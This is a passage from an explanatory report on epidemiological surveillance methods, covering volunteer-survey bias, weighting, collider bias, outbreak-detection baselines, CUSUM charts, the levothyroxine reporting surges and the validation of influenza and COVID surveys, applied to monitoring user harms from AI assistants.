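The American survey's designers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They conceded the overestimate but said they had built the survey to track changes over time and compare places, which it can do if its biases are stable or change slowly. They also objected to judging a survey by a single number. They estimated that, for deciding which areas should get resources, the survey was as useful as a random sample of thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week.

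This defence is reasonable in principle, and a monitor of AI assistants would rely on it too, but the survey's vaccination estimates didn't support it very well. The error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the increase as well as the level. Its ranking of the states barely agreed with the official ranking in March, though the two agreed much better by May.

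The error in a volunteer survey can change even when people's tendency to respond stays the same. Suppose vaccinated people are always twice as likely as unvaccinated people to answer. When 10 percent of the population is vaccinated, the survey estimate is 18 percent. When half is vaccinated, the estimate is 67 percent. The survey therefore shows an increase of 49 points when the true increase is 40.

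For rarer problems, the survey's figure tracks proportional changes more closely. In the example with 200 million users, suppose the true share rises from 10 to 12 percent while affected users remain 2.2 times as likely to volunteer as unaffected users. The survey's figure rises from 19.5 to 22.9 percent, an increase of 18 percent compared with a true increase of 20 percent. That would be accurate enough to raise an alarm. But if a news story made affected users 2.7 times as likely to volunteer, the survey's figure would rise to 23 percent with no change in harm, and nobody could distinguish the two cases from the survey alone.

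### What weighting can and can't repair

The standard correction for an unbalanced sample is weighting. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population but 10 percent of the volunteers, the analyst counts each of its members twice. In general, a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Weighting works if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group in the thing being measured. It also depends on which traits define the groups. The Facebook survey's designers weighted by age and gender, among other things, but not by education or race. People with only a high school education made up 21 percent of the weighted sample but 39 percent of American adults. In the Census Bureau's survey, 39 percent of that group said they had been vaccinated, compared with 67 percent of people with postgraduate degrees, so adding education to the weights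 would have reduced the Facebook survey's error.

Weighting by education and race probably wouldn't have removed the error. The Census Bureau weighted by both, and its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high, probably because vaccinated people were more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education. Some respondents may also have answered falsely. The weights also reduced the statistical precision of 75,000 answers to roughly that of 16,000.

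Weighting volunteers by background cannot correct the estimate when the problem being measured makes people more likely to volunteer. If 10 percent of both young and older users have become dependent on an assistant, and dependent users of any age are twice as likely to volunteer, the survey will find dependence in 18 percent of volunteers in each age group. Any weighting of the two groups will still give 18 percent. To correct the estimate, the analyst would need to know how much more often dependent users volunteer, which requires a separate measurement of dependence.

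Weighting can make the estimates worse. When Rehn and colleagues weighted the Swedish volunteers by age and sex, the new curve agreed less well with every other source, and a false peak appeared near the start of both seasons. They point out that the number of people reporting from each group varied from week to week. Small groups probably added to the problem. Children were 3 percent of the self-recruited volunteers and 19 percent of Swedes, so weighting would count each child about six times, and a few children with colds could move the national figure.

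### Collider bias

Selection can also create a false connection between two things that both influence who volunteers. Epidemiologists call this collider bias because the two causes "collide" in a common effect, here volunteering.

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users. A fifth use it heavily, a fifth are lonely, and the two traits are statistically independent. Users with one or both traits volunteer at a rate of 10 percent, and the rest at a rate of 1 percent.

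| | Users | Of whom lonely | Volunteers | Of whom lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) | 2,000 | 400 (20%) |
| Light use | 80,000 | 16,000 (20%) | 2,240 | 1,600 (71%) |

The assistant has no effect on loneliness, but it appears to reduce it greatly because light users among the volunteers are more than three times as likely to be lonely as heavy users. This difference comes from who joined. Most light users had no reason to join unless they were lonely, while heavy users joined whether they were lonely or not.

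The strength of the false connection depends on how the two reasons combine. If each reason multiplied the chance of volunteering by ten, so that every lonely heavy user joined, 71 percent of the volunteers in each row would be lonely. The sample would greatly overstate how common loneliness is, but heavy use would no longer appear to prevent it.

In influenza surveys, self-selection could make vaccination look more effective than it is. Health-conscious people join because the subject interests them, and they also tend to get vaccinated. Other people may join mainly because they have fallen ill. Some analysts leave out each person's first report, which removes part of this bias.

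### Who donates their chat logs

A monitor could ask volunteers for their conversations rather than rely on their descriptions. This is a form of data donation, in which people give researchers their own records, such as chat histories. The records don't depend on volunteers' memory, but sharing them is a much bigger request than filling in a weekly questionnaire, so fewer people agree.

For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited American users of the companion service Character.AI through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The survey paid $4, and 1,131 people completed it. Of these, 237 (21 percent) also donated chat histories for another $20. Donors had to install a browser extension and upload a file, which probably put off people less comfortable with computers.

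The donors differed from the other participants in ways that matter for the study's subject. They were more often single, had lower well-being, had used the service for longer and were more willing to tell a chatbot personal things. The study's text describes the donors as more intense users, but in its results table more intense users were less likely to donate when the other factors were held constant. Choosing companionship as the main reason for using the service made no detectable difference to whether people donated.

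Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which uses one equation to predict who donates and another to predict the outcome, here well-being. The model estimates whether the unexplained part of the decision to donate is correlated with the unexplained part of well-being, and adjusts the results for any correlation. Unlike weighting, it can in principle correct for bias that arises when people donate because of their well-being.

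The method works best when some variable affects donation but has no direct effect on the outcome, such as a randomly varied payment. Zhang and colleagues had no variable of this kind, because they used everything that predicted donation in their model (length of use, gender, age and relationship status) to predict well-being too. Their correction therefore depends largely on assumptions about how the unexplained variation in donation and well-being is distributed. They also left willingness to disclose and intensity of use out of the donation equation, although these were the two strongest predictors of donation in their own comparison.

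In the full survey, more intense use went with higher well-being, but this association disappeared in the analysis that used donated chats. The difference could be due to selection, the small number of donors, or the different way of measuring companionship. The link between companionship and lower well-being appeared in both analyses, which makes it somewhat more credible as a pattern among these participants, though it doesn't show which causes which.

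Participants also chose which conversations to donate and could delete passages first, so the sample was selected by conversation as well as by person. Someone might share fifty harmless conversations and withhold the one that worried them, and no model of who donates would correct for that.

Two studies from 2026 recruited through the same website and set stricter entry rules. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 138,000 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries. Sixty-one percent of the donors were men and 63 percent were under 35, almost the reverse of the typical influenza volunteer. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This requirement suits a study of how habits develop over time, but it excludes anyone who soon gave up on ChatGPT, perhaps after a bad experience.

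*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask chatbots to make personal judgments for them. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used chatbots for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. A program labelled each message, and participants gave the researchers only the labels and some usage statistics, not the conversations. Even with that protection, only 52 of the 139 (37 percent) completed the study. Privacy may not have been the main reason the others dropped out, since participants also had to request their data and come back a day or more later to upload it.

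The study also suggests why logs may be worth collecting. Participants underestimated how often they asked a chatbot to judge or decide for them, and many were surprised by the results. A questionnaire would have repeated their underestimate. But data from 52 people can't establish how common the habit is among all users, even with more than 140,000 messages, because the reliability of that estimate depends on how many people took part and how they came to do so.

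The way a request is presented may also affect who agrees. In *Me Among Us*, Chen and Pino (2026) asked 24 graduate students to donate their calendar data after they had explored it in one of three formats. Seven of eight agreed after seeing their own data compared with other students' data, five of eight after seeing only their own patterns, and three of eight after seeing their data as part of the institution's. With groups this small, the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, two monitors that ask the same users for the same chats could get quite different donors.

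## How does a surveillance system decide what level is normal?

Whether 130 reports in a week are alarming depends on how many to expect in an ordinary week and how much ordinary weeks vary. Public health agencies estimate both from past data. They predict this week's count assuming nothing unusual is happening, then check whether the actual count is too far above the prediction to be chance.

### Estimating the baseline

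One of the simplest methods is the Early Aberration Reporting System of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) describes its basic version, which averages the last seven daily counts and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above that average. If the counts followed a bell curve and analysts knew the true average and spread, there would be a false alarm about once in 740 days. Estimating both from only seven counts makes false alarms more frequent, about once in 65 days.

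Seven days of data also can't reveal a seasonal pattern. Influenza peaks in winter, and students probably use AI assistants less in the holidays. Analysts can allow for this by comparing week 45 with weeks 43 to 47 of earlier years. Alternatively, they can fit a yearly wave to all the past data, which is called seasonal regression:

expected count in week *t* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × sin(2π*t*/52) + *d* × cos(2π*t*/52)

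Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is a steady trend, and *c* and *d* together set the height and timing of the wave. The analyst chooses the four numbers that best fit the past data.

Many European health agencies use a more elaborate regression, the Farrington method. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the UK Health Security Agency runs every week. This version fits a trend and a seasonal pattern to the previous five years of weekly counts. It gives less weight to weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't raise the baseline and hide a new one.

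The method also estimates how much the counts vary. If cases occurred independently, a disease with an average of 100 cases a week would have a standard deviation of about 10. Real cases come in clusters, so the spread is usually larger. If it is 20, the level that only 1 percent of ordinary weeks exceed rises from 123 to 147. The UK agency is stricter and sets its threshold at 0.5 percent. It then calculates an exceedance score:

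score = (observed − expected) / (threshold − expected)

With 100 cases expected and a threshold of 150, a count of 130 scores 0.6. A score of 1 or more raises an alarm.

The rule of three standard deviations can give too many false alarms when counts are small. In an example from Allévius and Höhle, where the past counts are all ones and twos, it gives a false alarm almost 10 percent of the time. The bell curve describes such small numbers poorly, and the Farrington method avoids the problem by using a distribution meant for counts. A monitor looking for something as rare as AI-linked delusions would often have counts this small.

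Simms and colleagues explain that the trend line captures long-term changes in how doctors find and report cases. It would also absorb a slow increase in harm, making that increase hard to detect. A moving average has the same weakness. If weekly reports rise by one a week from 100, they reach 152 after a year, yet each count is only about four above the average of the previous seven weeks, well within the usual variation of 10.

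### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes because it carries each week's excess over to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For a series of counts, the rule is:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

Here *y*ₜ is this week's count and *m* is the expected count. The allowance *k* is an excess too small to care about, and analysts often set it at half the increase they want to detect. *S* starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of weeks with low counts doesn't offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*.

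In this invented example, a monitor expects 100 reports a week with a standard deviation of 10 and wants to detect a lasting increase of 10. So *k* is 5 and *h* is 40.

| Week | Reports | Reports minus 105 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 93 | −12 | 0 |
| 5 | 112 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 109 | 4 | 11 |
| 7 | 118 | 13 | 24 |
| 8 | 107 | 2 | 26 |
| 9 | 116 | 11 | 37 |
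| 10 | 114 | 9 | 46 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 10 because six weeks in a row were above 105. No single week came near 123, the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

If the counts follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about once every six and a half years. On average, they detect a lasting increase of 10 reports after about eight weeks. Testing each week separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 25 weeks to detect the same increase.

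This method needs an accurate baseline. If the expected count is really 110, because more people have joined or started using the assistant, the sum climbs just as it would if harm had increased. Charting a rate is therefore safer than charting a raw count.

### Two hundred series

Tracking twenty indicators, such as lost sleep or hours of use, for each of ten AI models produces 200 data series. Testing each series weekly means 10,400 tests a year. A false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 104 false alarms a year, or two a week. If five real changes occurred that year and the system detected all of them, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real.

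The monitor could raise its thresholds to reduce false alarms. To get only one a year, each test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent. For a series that averages 100, this would raise the threshold from 123 to 137, and smaller changes would go unnoticed for longer. Checking false alarms about rare problems can take up much of the work. In a test on 959 diseases, *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* found that the rarest diseases had the lowest false-positive rates but produced the most false alarms, because so many of the diseases were rare.

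Testing totals as well as their parts can help people interpret an alarm. Allévius and Höhle describe a study that applied the Farrington method to rabies in foxes in the German state of Hesse, testing 26 districts, three larger areas and the whole state. The method identified the districts where an outbreak occurred in March 2000. A monitor of AI assistants could similarly test all assistants together, then each company's, then each model. An increase everywhere at once would more likely come from the survey or the news than from one model.

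### What happens after an alarm

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University checks up to five million public health data points a day. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) report in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* that the alert thresholds they tried produced tens of thousands of alerts daily. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and went back to browsing charts, guided by intuition and the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether uninteresting alerts meant that the day was calm or that the thresholds were badly chosen.

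The group replaced the alerts with a ranking. A program scores each data point by how far it departs from expectations. Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when the rest no longer seems worth reviewing. They compare each point with neighbouring regions, then record the type of event and its severity. They can also combine events, as one reviewer did after seeing repeated jumps in respiratory illness in several parts of Puerto Rico.

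Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the old charts and about five times as fast as with an earlier, bare-bones version of the ranking. But there were only three reviewers, and the team introduced its changes one after another without a comparison group. Recording events faster also doesn't mean judging them correctly. The study does show fairly convincingly that people kept using the ranked list after they had abandoned the alerts.

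Delphi never considered removing the human reviewers. A jump in hospital admissions may come from an outbreak or from a change in how hospitals record admissions. A person who has heard about the change can dismiss the jump at once, while a program might need several days to adapt. The officials who used the data also wanted a human to verify every finding, partly because of liability.

England had a false jump of this kind in March 2021. Its daily system compared COVID-19 cases with the number of tests and gave each of 316 local areas a red, amber or green rating. Then secondary schools began testing their pupils regularly, and the number of tests rose sharply. The share of positive tests fell, then rose about a week later as testing dropped back, and more areas turned red. Simms and colleagues concluded that the swings were spurious and took the number of tests out of the model. A monitor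 that divides harms by conversations could have the same problem if a free offer brought in many casual users who soon left.

### People who join because they are ill

Recruitment can create a false alarm too, because volunteers are more likely to report an illness the first time they respond than later. Some join because they have fallen ill. *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour to estimate the magnitude* (Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues, 2011), a study of FluSurvey during the 2009 influenza pandemic, suggests that new volunteers may also have described an illness from weeks earlier, whereas the survey asked returning volunteers only about the past week.

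This first-report effect matters most when many people join at once. Suppose 3 percent of 10,000 regular volunteers are ill, and a news story brings in 2,000 new ones, of whom 10 percent are ill. The overall rate rises from 3 to 4.2 percent, although nobody else has fallen ill. The usual remedy is to discard everyone's first report, which keeps the rate at 3 percent.

Discarding first reports would have removed 59 percent of the people who reported in 2009, because only 41 percent reported again. It also relies on people getting better. Someone who joined because of influenza will probably be well within a few weeks, but someone who joined because they felt dependent on a chatbot may still feel dependent after twenty reports. For lasting problems, it would be better to count new cases among volunteers who didn't have the problem when they joined.

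### New thyroid tablets in New Zealand

Publicity can also change what existing users report. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, with no matching rise in harm. It is hard to recognise, even when a laboratory can test the product.

About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking Eltroxin, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, when its manufacturer changed the tablets in July 2007. The active ingredient still came from the same Austrian factory, but several inactive ingredients were different. According to *The Eltroxin formulation change*, by the country's medicines regulator, Medsafe, the national monitoring centre had received only 14 reports about the drug since 1973. It got its first report about the new tablets in October 2007, and by the end of August 2008 it had 663. Of these, 622 arrived after newspapers and television covered the story in mid-June. By the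 end of the year the total was 1,384, though Medsafe (2009) noted that reports had tailed off.

Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story, from 6 to 18.5 after the second, and from 12 to 15.5 after the third, though the third increase could be due to chance. The increase after the second story came only from symptoms mentioned in the programme. The tablets alone seem unlikely to have produced that pattern. Some viewers probably recognised a symptom they already had, and others may have developed one because they expected it (the nocebo effect).

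Independent laboratory tests were mostly reassuring. According to Medsafe's *Media Conference Information* (2008), the new tablets contained 91.9 to 100 percent of the labelled dose and the old ones 97.7 to 100 percent, both within the permitted range of 90 to 110 percent.

The new tablets had also been through a bioequivalence study, which compares how much of a drug reaches the blood and how quickly. The international rule requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between two products to lie between 80 and 125 percent. One result, the peak level after subtracting the hormone that the body makes itself, missed this range with an interval of 77 to 89 percent. Medsafe accepted the tablets anyway, because levothyroxine stays in the blood for days and the total dose absorbed matters more than the peak. Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change* adds that the study had 36 healthy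 volunteers. It compared the new tablets with another formulation once sold in New Zealand, not with the one patients were switching from.

So some of the reports may have reflected a real effect. The specialists Medsafe consulted thought most of the patients were probably absorbing less of the hormone and needed a different dose. The monitoring centre had 92 reports of people who improved after they stopped taking the new tablets, and 30 of symptoms that came back when they started again. Its director acknowledged that media attention might have influenced the reports but concluded that "a real issue is apparent". But the headaches and eye pain had no obvious explanation, and Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had seen no such increase with the same tablets.

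Contrary to the usual interpretation, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* that the publicity may have brought reporting closer to what it should have been, since people normally report few side effects.

Both readings could be true, and report counts can't separate them. Suppose 10 percent of the 70,000 patients felt tired or had headaches for reasons unrelated to the tablets. If publicity persuaded a tenth of those patients to report, there would be 700 reports even if the new formulation had harmed no one. A few hundred patients who really were absorbing too little could go unnoticed among them.

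### The same drug in France

The same thing happened in France on a larger scale. In March 2017, Merck replaced the lactose in its levothyroxine tablets, Levothyrox, with mannitol and citric acid. In August, patients began reporting in large numbers through a health ministry website. ANSM's *Enquête officielle (3ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX* (2018), an investigation for the French medicines agency, counted 31,411 reports by April 2018 among about 2.2 million people who had taken the new tablets. That rate of 1.4 percent was close to New Zealand's 1 percent by September 2008.

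The surge in reports overwhelmed the reporting system. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that of 1,544 patient reports reviewed at the centre in Nice for 2017, 1,372 were about Levothyrox. Staff who had to read them all would have had less time to look for problems with other drugs.

Blood tests didn't explain the symptoms. Doctors check a patient's dose by measuring TSH, a hormone that rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone and falls when it has too much. ANSM found the same complaints, such as tiredness, headaches and insomnia, in patients whose TSH was high, low or normal. The switch did seem to have disturbed thyroid hormone levels in a small number of patients.

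Patients most often dated their first symptoms to June and July, before the mass reporting began in August. ANSM took this as support for the idea that any side effects appear soon after the switch. The timing is also evidence that publicity did not create all the symptoms, but many patients worked out the date afterwards, when they already knew that their tablets had changed in the spring. The investigators eventually concluded that even a very large number of reports could no longer advance the inquiry.

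French scientists also disagreed about whether the tablets' approval trial could have ruled out a problem. The trial had 204 participants and found the old and new tablets equivalent on average, within a narrow range of 0.90 to 1.11 (Concordet, Gandia and colleagues, 2020). But if half of patients absorbed 20 percent more from the new tablets and half absorbed 20 percent less, the average would be unchanged and nearly everyone would be on the wrong dose. *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* (2019), by the same team, had reanalysed the trial person by person. More than half of the volunteers fell outside the range, according to Nicolas's (2019) comment on the article.

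That figure is less damning than it looks, because a person's absorption also varies from day to day. If it typically varies by 15 percent, about six people in ten would fall outside the range even if they took the same tablet twice. Researchers have to test each tablet in the same person more than once to separate a lasting individual difference from daily variation. In their reply to Coste and others (2019), Concordet and colleagues said they had never tried to explain the reported symptoms, only to challenge the use of averages to decide whether patients can safely switch.

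A surge in reports can have a measurable cause and not be just a media effect. When the levothyroxine brand Thyrax ran short in the Netherlands, patients switched to other brands at the same dose, and reports of symptoms rose. According to *Hypothyroidism*, blood tests showed signs of overdosing in 24 to 63 percent of those who switched, while about 20 percent of those who stayed on Thyrax had TSH outside the normal range.

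### An update that users know about

A model update is a lot like a new drug formulation. The product keeps its name, the company may consider the new version equivalent or better, and some users are sure something has gone wrong. Complaints after an announced update may therefore reflect the update, the announcement or both.

Keeping model changes quiet wouldn't solve the problem, because users who don't know about a change may blame its harmful effects on something else. When Israel's Eltroxin tablets changed in 2011, health professionals didn't know, so they failed to connect patients' symptoms with the new formulation, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*.

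News is less likely to distort the results of a regular questionnaire than those of a complaints form, because the same people answer whether or not there is news. But it can still affect what they notice and how they feel. It would help to ask the same neutral questions every week, without mentioning the update, and to ask separately whether volunteers have heard about it. Analysts could also check whether the increase is confined to problems mentioned in the news, as Faasse and colleagues did.

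Another check is to compare users of the updated assistant with users of other assistants. Suppose the share who report poor sleep rises from 8 to 11 percent in the first group and from 8 to 10 percent in the second. Two of the first group's three percentage points probably come from something that affected everyone, such as the season or general worry about AI. The remaining point could come from the update, but it could also come from news about the updated assistant, which will affect its own users most.

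*Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* describes how ANSM matched 1,037,553 people who had received the new Levothyrox in spring 2017 with the same number of similar people who had received the old one a year earlier, and followed both groups through health records. This comparison doesn't depend on who chooses to report, but publicity could still affect it because worried patients see their doctors more often. For an AI assistant, the cleanest comparison would be for the company to give the update to a random half of users first and measure both halves in the same weeks.

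### A product with no past

A new assistant has no five-year history. England had the same problem with COVID-19, so Simms and colleagues adapted the Farrington method to use only 42 days of data, from 15 to 56 days before the current date. Their version adjusted for the day of the week but not for the season. They couldn't calculate how many real outbreaks it caught, because nobody knew exactly when and where those had occurred.

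A short history makes the monitor less sensitive. With years of data on a series that averages 100 reports a week, the 1 percent threshold is about 123. With seven weeks of data and the same spread, it is about 134, because the analyst has to allow for errors in the baseline. If the company changes the model every month or two, the baseline may never get much longer than seven weeks unless analysts pool data from several versions.

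The other problem is that a baseline collected after launch already includes any harm the product does, and more data wouldn't fix that. If an assistant has disturbed its users' sleep since the first day, the system will treat disturbed sleep as normal and won't flag it. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare users with people who don't use the assistant, or with themselves before they started. Half of Americans already use a chatbot every week, so people who haven't started yet are getting harder to find.

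## Do volunteer reports agree with independent measurements?

Volunteers' reports can be steady from week to week and still be wrong, so epidemiologists compare them with measurements that don't depend on who volunteers. They can check whether both sources rise and fall together, whether both give about the same share of people ill, and whether the people the survey counts as cases really have the disease. A survey may do well on one of these checks and badly on another. For example, reports that overstate illness fivefold every week will still rise and fall at the right times.

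### Timing

Influenza surveys are usually compared with sentinel surveillance, in which a fixed sample of doctors reports how many patients consult them with influenza-like illness. In Europe these doctors usually make up 1 to 5 percent of a country's general practitioners. Marquet, Bartelds and colleagues (2006), in *Internet-based monitoring of influenza-like illness (ILI) in the general population*, made the first such comparison for the Dutch volunteers, using data from the winter of 2003–04.

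Volunteer reports have generally agreed with independent measurements on timing. *Ten-year performance of Influenzanet* (van Noort, 2015) found that the first ten years of Influenzanet data were consistent with the doctors' data. *Eight Years of the Great Influenza Survey to Monitor Influenza-Like Illness* (Vandendijck, Faes and Hens, 2013) found good to excellent agreement in Flanders.

Two networks of doctors were running in France in the winters of 2012–13 and 2013–14. One counted cases of influenza-like illness with a fever of at least 39 °C, and the other counted acute respiratory infections, a wider group that includes many colds. In *The potential value of crowdsourced surveillance systems in supplementing sentinel influenza networks*, Guerrisi, Turbelin and colleagues (2018) compared both networks with GrippeNet.fr, Influenzanet's French branch, which had about 5,000 participants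 a week.

In the first winter, the correlation between the volunteers' raw figures and the influenza network's was only 0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The volunteers' curve had a large early peak that the network's doctors hadn't seen. The peak disappeared when the analysts dropped each new volunteer's first report, and the correlation rose to 0.87. In the second winter, dropping those reports made almost no difference. With the best case definitions, correlations reached 0.91 to 0.96, but the analysts picked those definitions because they fitted these two winters, so the correlation would probably be a little lower in a new winter. Under most definitions, the volunteers' peak came a week before the doctors', perhaps because people wait before they see a doctor.

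### Level

Volunteer reports and independent measurements are much further apart on the level of illness. Koppeschaar and colleagues compared volunteers with sentinel doctors in the Netherlands over the winters from 2010–11 to 2015–16. In 22 weeks of observation, 6 to 14 percent of the volunteers had an influenza-like illness, while the doctors' figures for the same period were 0.8 to 2 percent.

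People who never see a doctor probably account for most of this gap. Koppeschaar and colleagues don't report what share of ill Dutch volunteers saw one, but the Danish survey is a rough guide: 22 percent of illnesses there led to a visit under the broad European definition. If the Dutch rate was the same, then in a winter when 14 percent fell ill, about 3 percent would have seen a doctor and 11 percent would not. That 11 percent would account for about nine-tenths of the gap between 14 and 2 percent.

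That estimate is sensitive to the Danish figure. If 34 percent of ill people sought medical attention, as in Denmark under the stricter fever definition, those who did not would explain a little over three-quarters of the gap. If 71 percent sought it, as in Belgium, those who did not would explain only a third. Switzerland was closer to Belgium. *Grippenet*, a study of the Swiss survey, found that 57 to 64 percent of people with an influenza-like illness sought medical attention.

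The rest of the gap may come from delay and from the Dutch doctors' stricter definition, which requires a fever. Dutch volunteers who see a doctor tend to wait five to seven days, compared with one or two in southern Europe, so some may no longer have a fever when the doctor sees them.

The doctors' count is a poor standard for judging the level of influenza in the community. Flu Watch, a British household study, used laboratory tests to find influenza between 2009 and 2011. Its rate of confirmed infection averaged 22 times the rate from doctors' surveillance, according to Fong, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Virus Watch COVID-19 Positivity, Incidence, and Hospitalization Rates*.

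Choices about counting can also change the level of the measured rate without changing its timing. Guerrisi and colleagues measured the typical error in the French volunteers' rate as a multiple of the average rate. Under the European definition, the error was about 0.15 when they compared the volunteers with the respiratory network, but between 7 and 17 when they used the influenza network. In the first winter, the analysts could divide by everyone with at least two reports, about 4,200 people a week, or only by those who had reported that week, about 2,800. Using the smaller denominator barely changed the correlation with the influenza network, which was 0.90 instead of 0.89, but increased the error from 1.0 to 1.7.

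### When the official count was wrong

In the influenza pandemic of 2009, volunteers' answers corrected the official estimate. Health authorities in England knew how many people consulted a doctor or the national pandemic service, and what share of the patients they tested had the new virus. To get from there to the number of people ill, they needed one more figure:

cases = consultations × share testing positive / share of ill people who seek care

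Nobody had measured the last term, so the authorities assumed that 30 percent of ill people sought care at first and 50 percent did after the pandemic service opened in July. FluSurvey, which started that month, asked its volunteers whether they had sought care. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues found that the share had instead fallen, from 43 percent at the start of the epidemic to 32 percent at the end. Public anxiety was high in the summer, and by autumn people knew that the illness was usually mild.

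Suppose that doctors see 1,000 confirmed cases in a week of July and the same number in a week of December. Based on FluSurvey's figures for the share of ill people who see a doctor, about 2,300 people were ill in the July week and about 3,100 in the December week. The number of ill people rose by about a third while the doctors' count stayed the same.

The corrected total was 1.1 million cases, 40 percent more than the best official estimate of 780,000. The correction also moved the peak from the week of 13 July, as estimated at the time, to the week of 19 October, and raised the share of cases from September onwards from 63 to 72 percent. Deaths, which don't depend on who decides to see a doctor, fit the corrected curve better, since 80 percent of them occurred in the autumn wave. With more cases and the same number of deaths, the estimated fatality rate fell from 26 to 17 per 100,000 cases.

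FluSurvey's 5,738 volunteers were not typical of England's population, and only 1,522 of their reports described an influenza-like illness. But the method assumes only that ill volunteers seek care about as often as other ill people of their age. That is easier to believe than the assumption that volunteers fall ill as often as other people, though it is still uncertain. Some volunteers may have filled in the survey on the first day of an illness and seen a doctor later, which would make the estimated share who sought care too low and the estimated number of cases too high.

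The same question would be useful in a survey about AI assistants. If volunteers who describe a problem also say whether they complained to the company or anyone else, analysts could estimate *p*, the share of cases that someone reports. They could then tell whether complaints fell because of fewer problems or because people had stopped bothering to complain.

### When nobody has a good standard

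Sweden's Hälsorapport survey recruited only by invitation. In October 2013 the public health agency wrote to 34,748 people drawn at random from the population register, and 9.3 percent joined. *High added value of a population-based participatory surveillance system* (Pini, Merk and colleagues, 2017) reports that those who joined answered 81 percent of the weekly questionnaires over the following year.

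It was harder to tell whether their answers were right, because Sweden had no other measure of illness in the community. In 2014 it replaced the sentinel doctors' count of influenza-like illness with an algorithm that estimates influenza from searches on a medical advice website. Pini and colleagues compared Hälsorapport with the data that were available.

| Volunteers' reports | Compared with | Correlation |
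|---|---|---|
| Stomach illness | Searches for "winter vomiting disease" | 0.81 |
| Stomach illness | Share of laboratory samples positive for norovirus | 0.66 |
| Respiratory illness | Searches for "cough" | 0.77 |
| Influenza-like illness | The search algorithm's influenza estimate | 0.63 |
| Influenza-like illness | Calls to a health line about fever in children | 0.53 |

Agreement was worst for influenza. The algorithm's curve had a clear peak that winter, but the volunteers' curve didn't. Pini and colleagues suggest that when influenza is known to be going around, people see a doctor more readily and doctors diagnose it more readily, and that the algorithm reflects this. An explanation at least as likely is that Hälsorapport used the European case definition, which in France followed the count of all respiratory infections better than the count of influenza-like illness. If that definition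 includes too many colds, inviting people at random won't correct that.

If two imperfect measures disagree and there is no third to compare them with, nobody can tell which is wrong. A system for monitoring AI assistants would start in this position, and agreement with a measure such as search traffic would support its results only modestly.

### ZOE and the national infection survey

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a far better standard. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly swabbed a random sample of households, whether or not anyone felt ill. Between March and September 2020, more than 2.8 million people in England joined the COVID Symptom Study, a phone app from the company ZOE where users logged their health each day.

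The app's estimate of new cases combined symptom reports with test results. Users who had recently logged good health and then reported any symptom counted as "newly sick", and the government offered them a swab test. Analysts multiplied the share of users who were newly sick by the share of tests that were positive. If 1 in 1,000 users fell sick on a given day and 2 percent of the tests were positive, the estimate would be 20 new cases per million people.

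Varsavsky, Graham and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting COVID-19 infection hotspots in England using large-scale self-reported data*, found that this estimate fell with the ONS curve in the summer of 2020 and rose with it in September. The levels agreed less well. Of the study's two measures of how many people were infected at one time, the one that relied mainly on symptoms was slightly above the ONS figure, after allowing for infections without symptoms, and the one that made fuller use of the tests was consistently below it.

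In July 2021 the app got the direction wrong as well. On 15 July, days before England lifted most of its restrictions, ZOE's *New cases plateau ahead of Freedom Day* (2021) put new cases in the UK at 33,118 a day, about the same as the week before. Among unvaccinated people they had apparently fallen by 22 percent. The next day, ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2021) showed that infections in England were still rising, with 577,700 people infected in the week to 10 July. A week later ONS put the number at 741,700. ZOE's reading was understandable, since a second random-sample survey, REACT-1, suggested that infections were growing more slowly by 12 July, though still growing, according to Imperial College London's *Coronavirus infections three times lower in double vaccinated people*.

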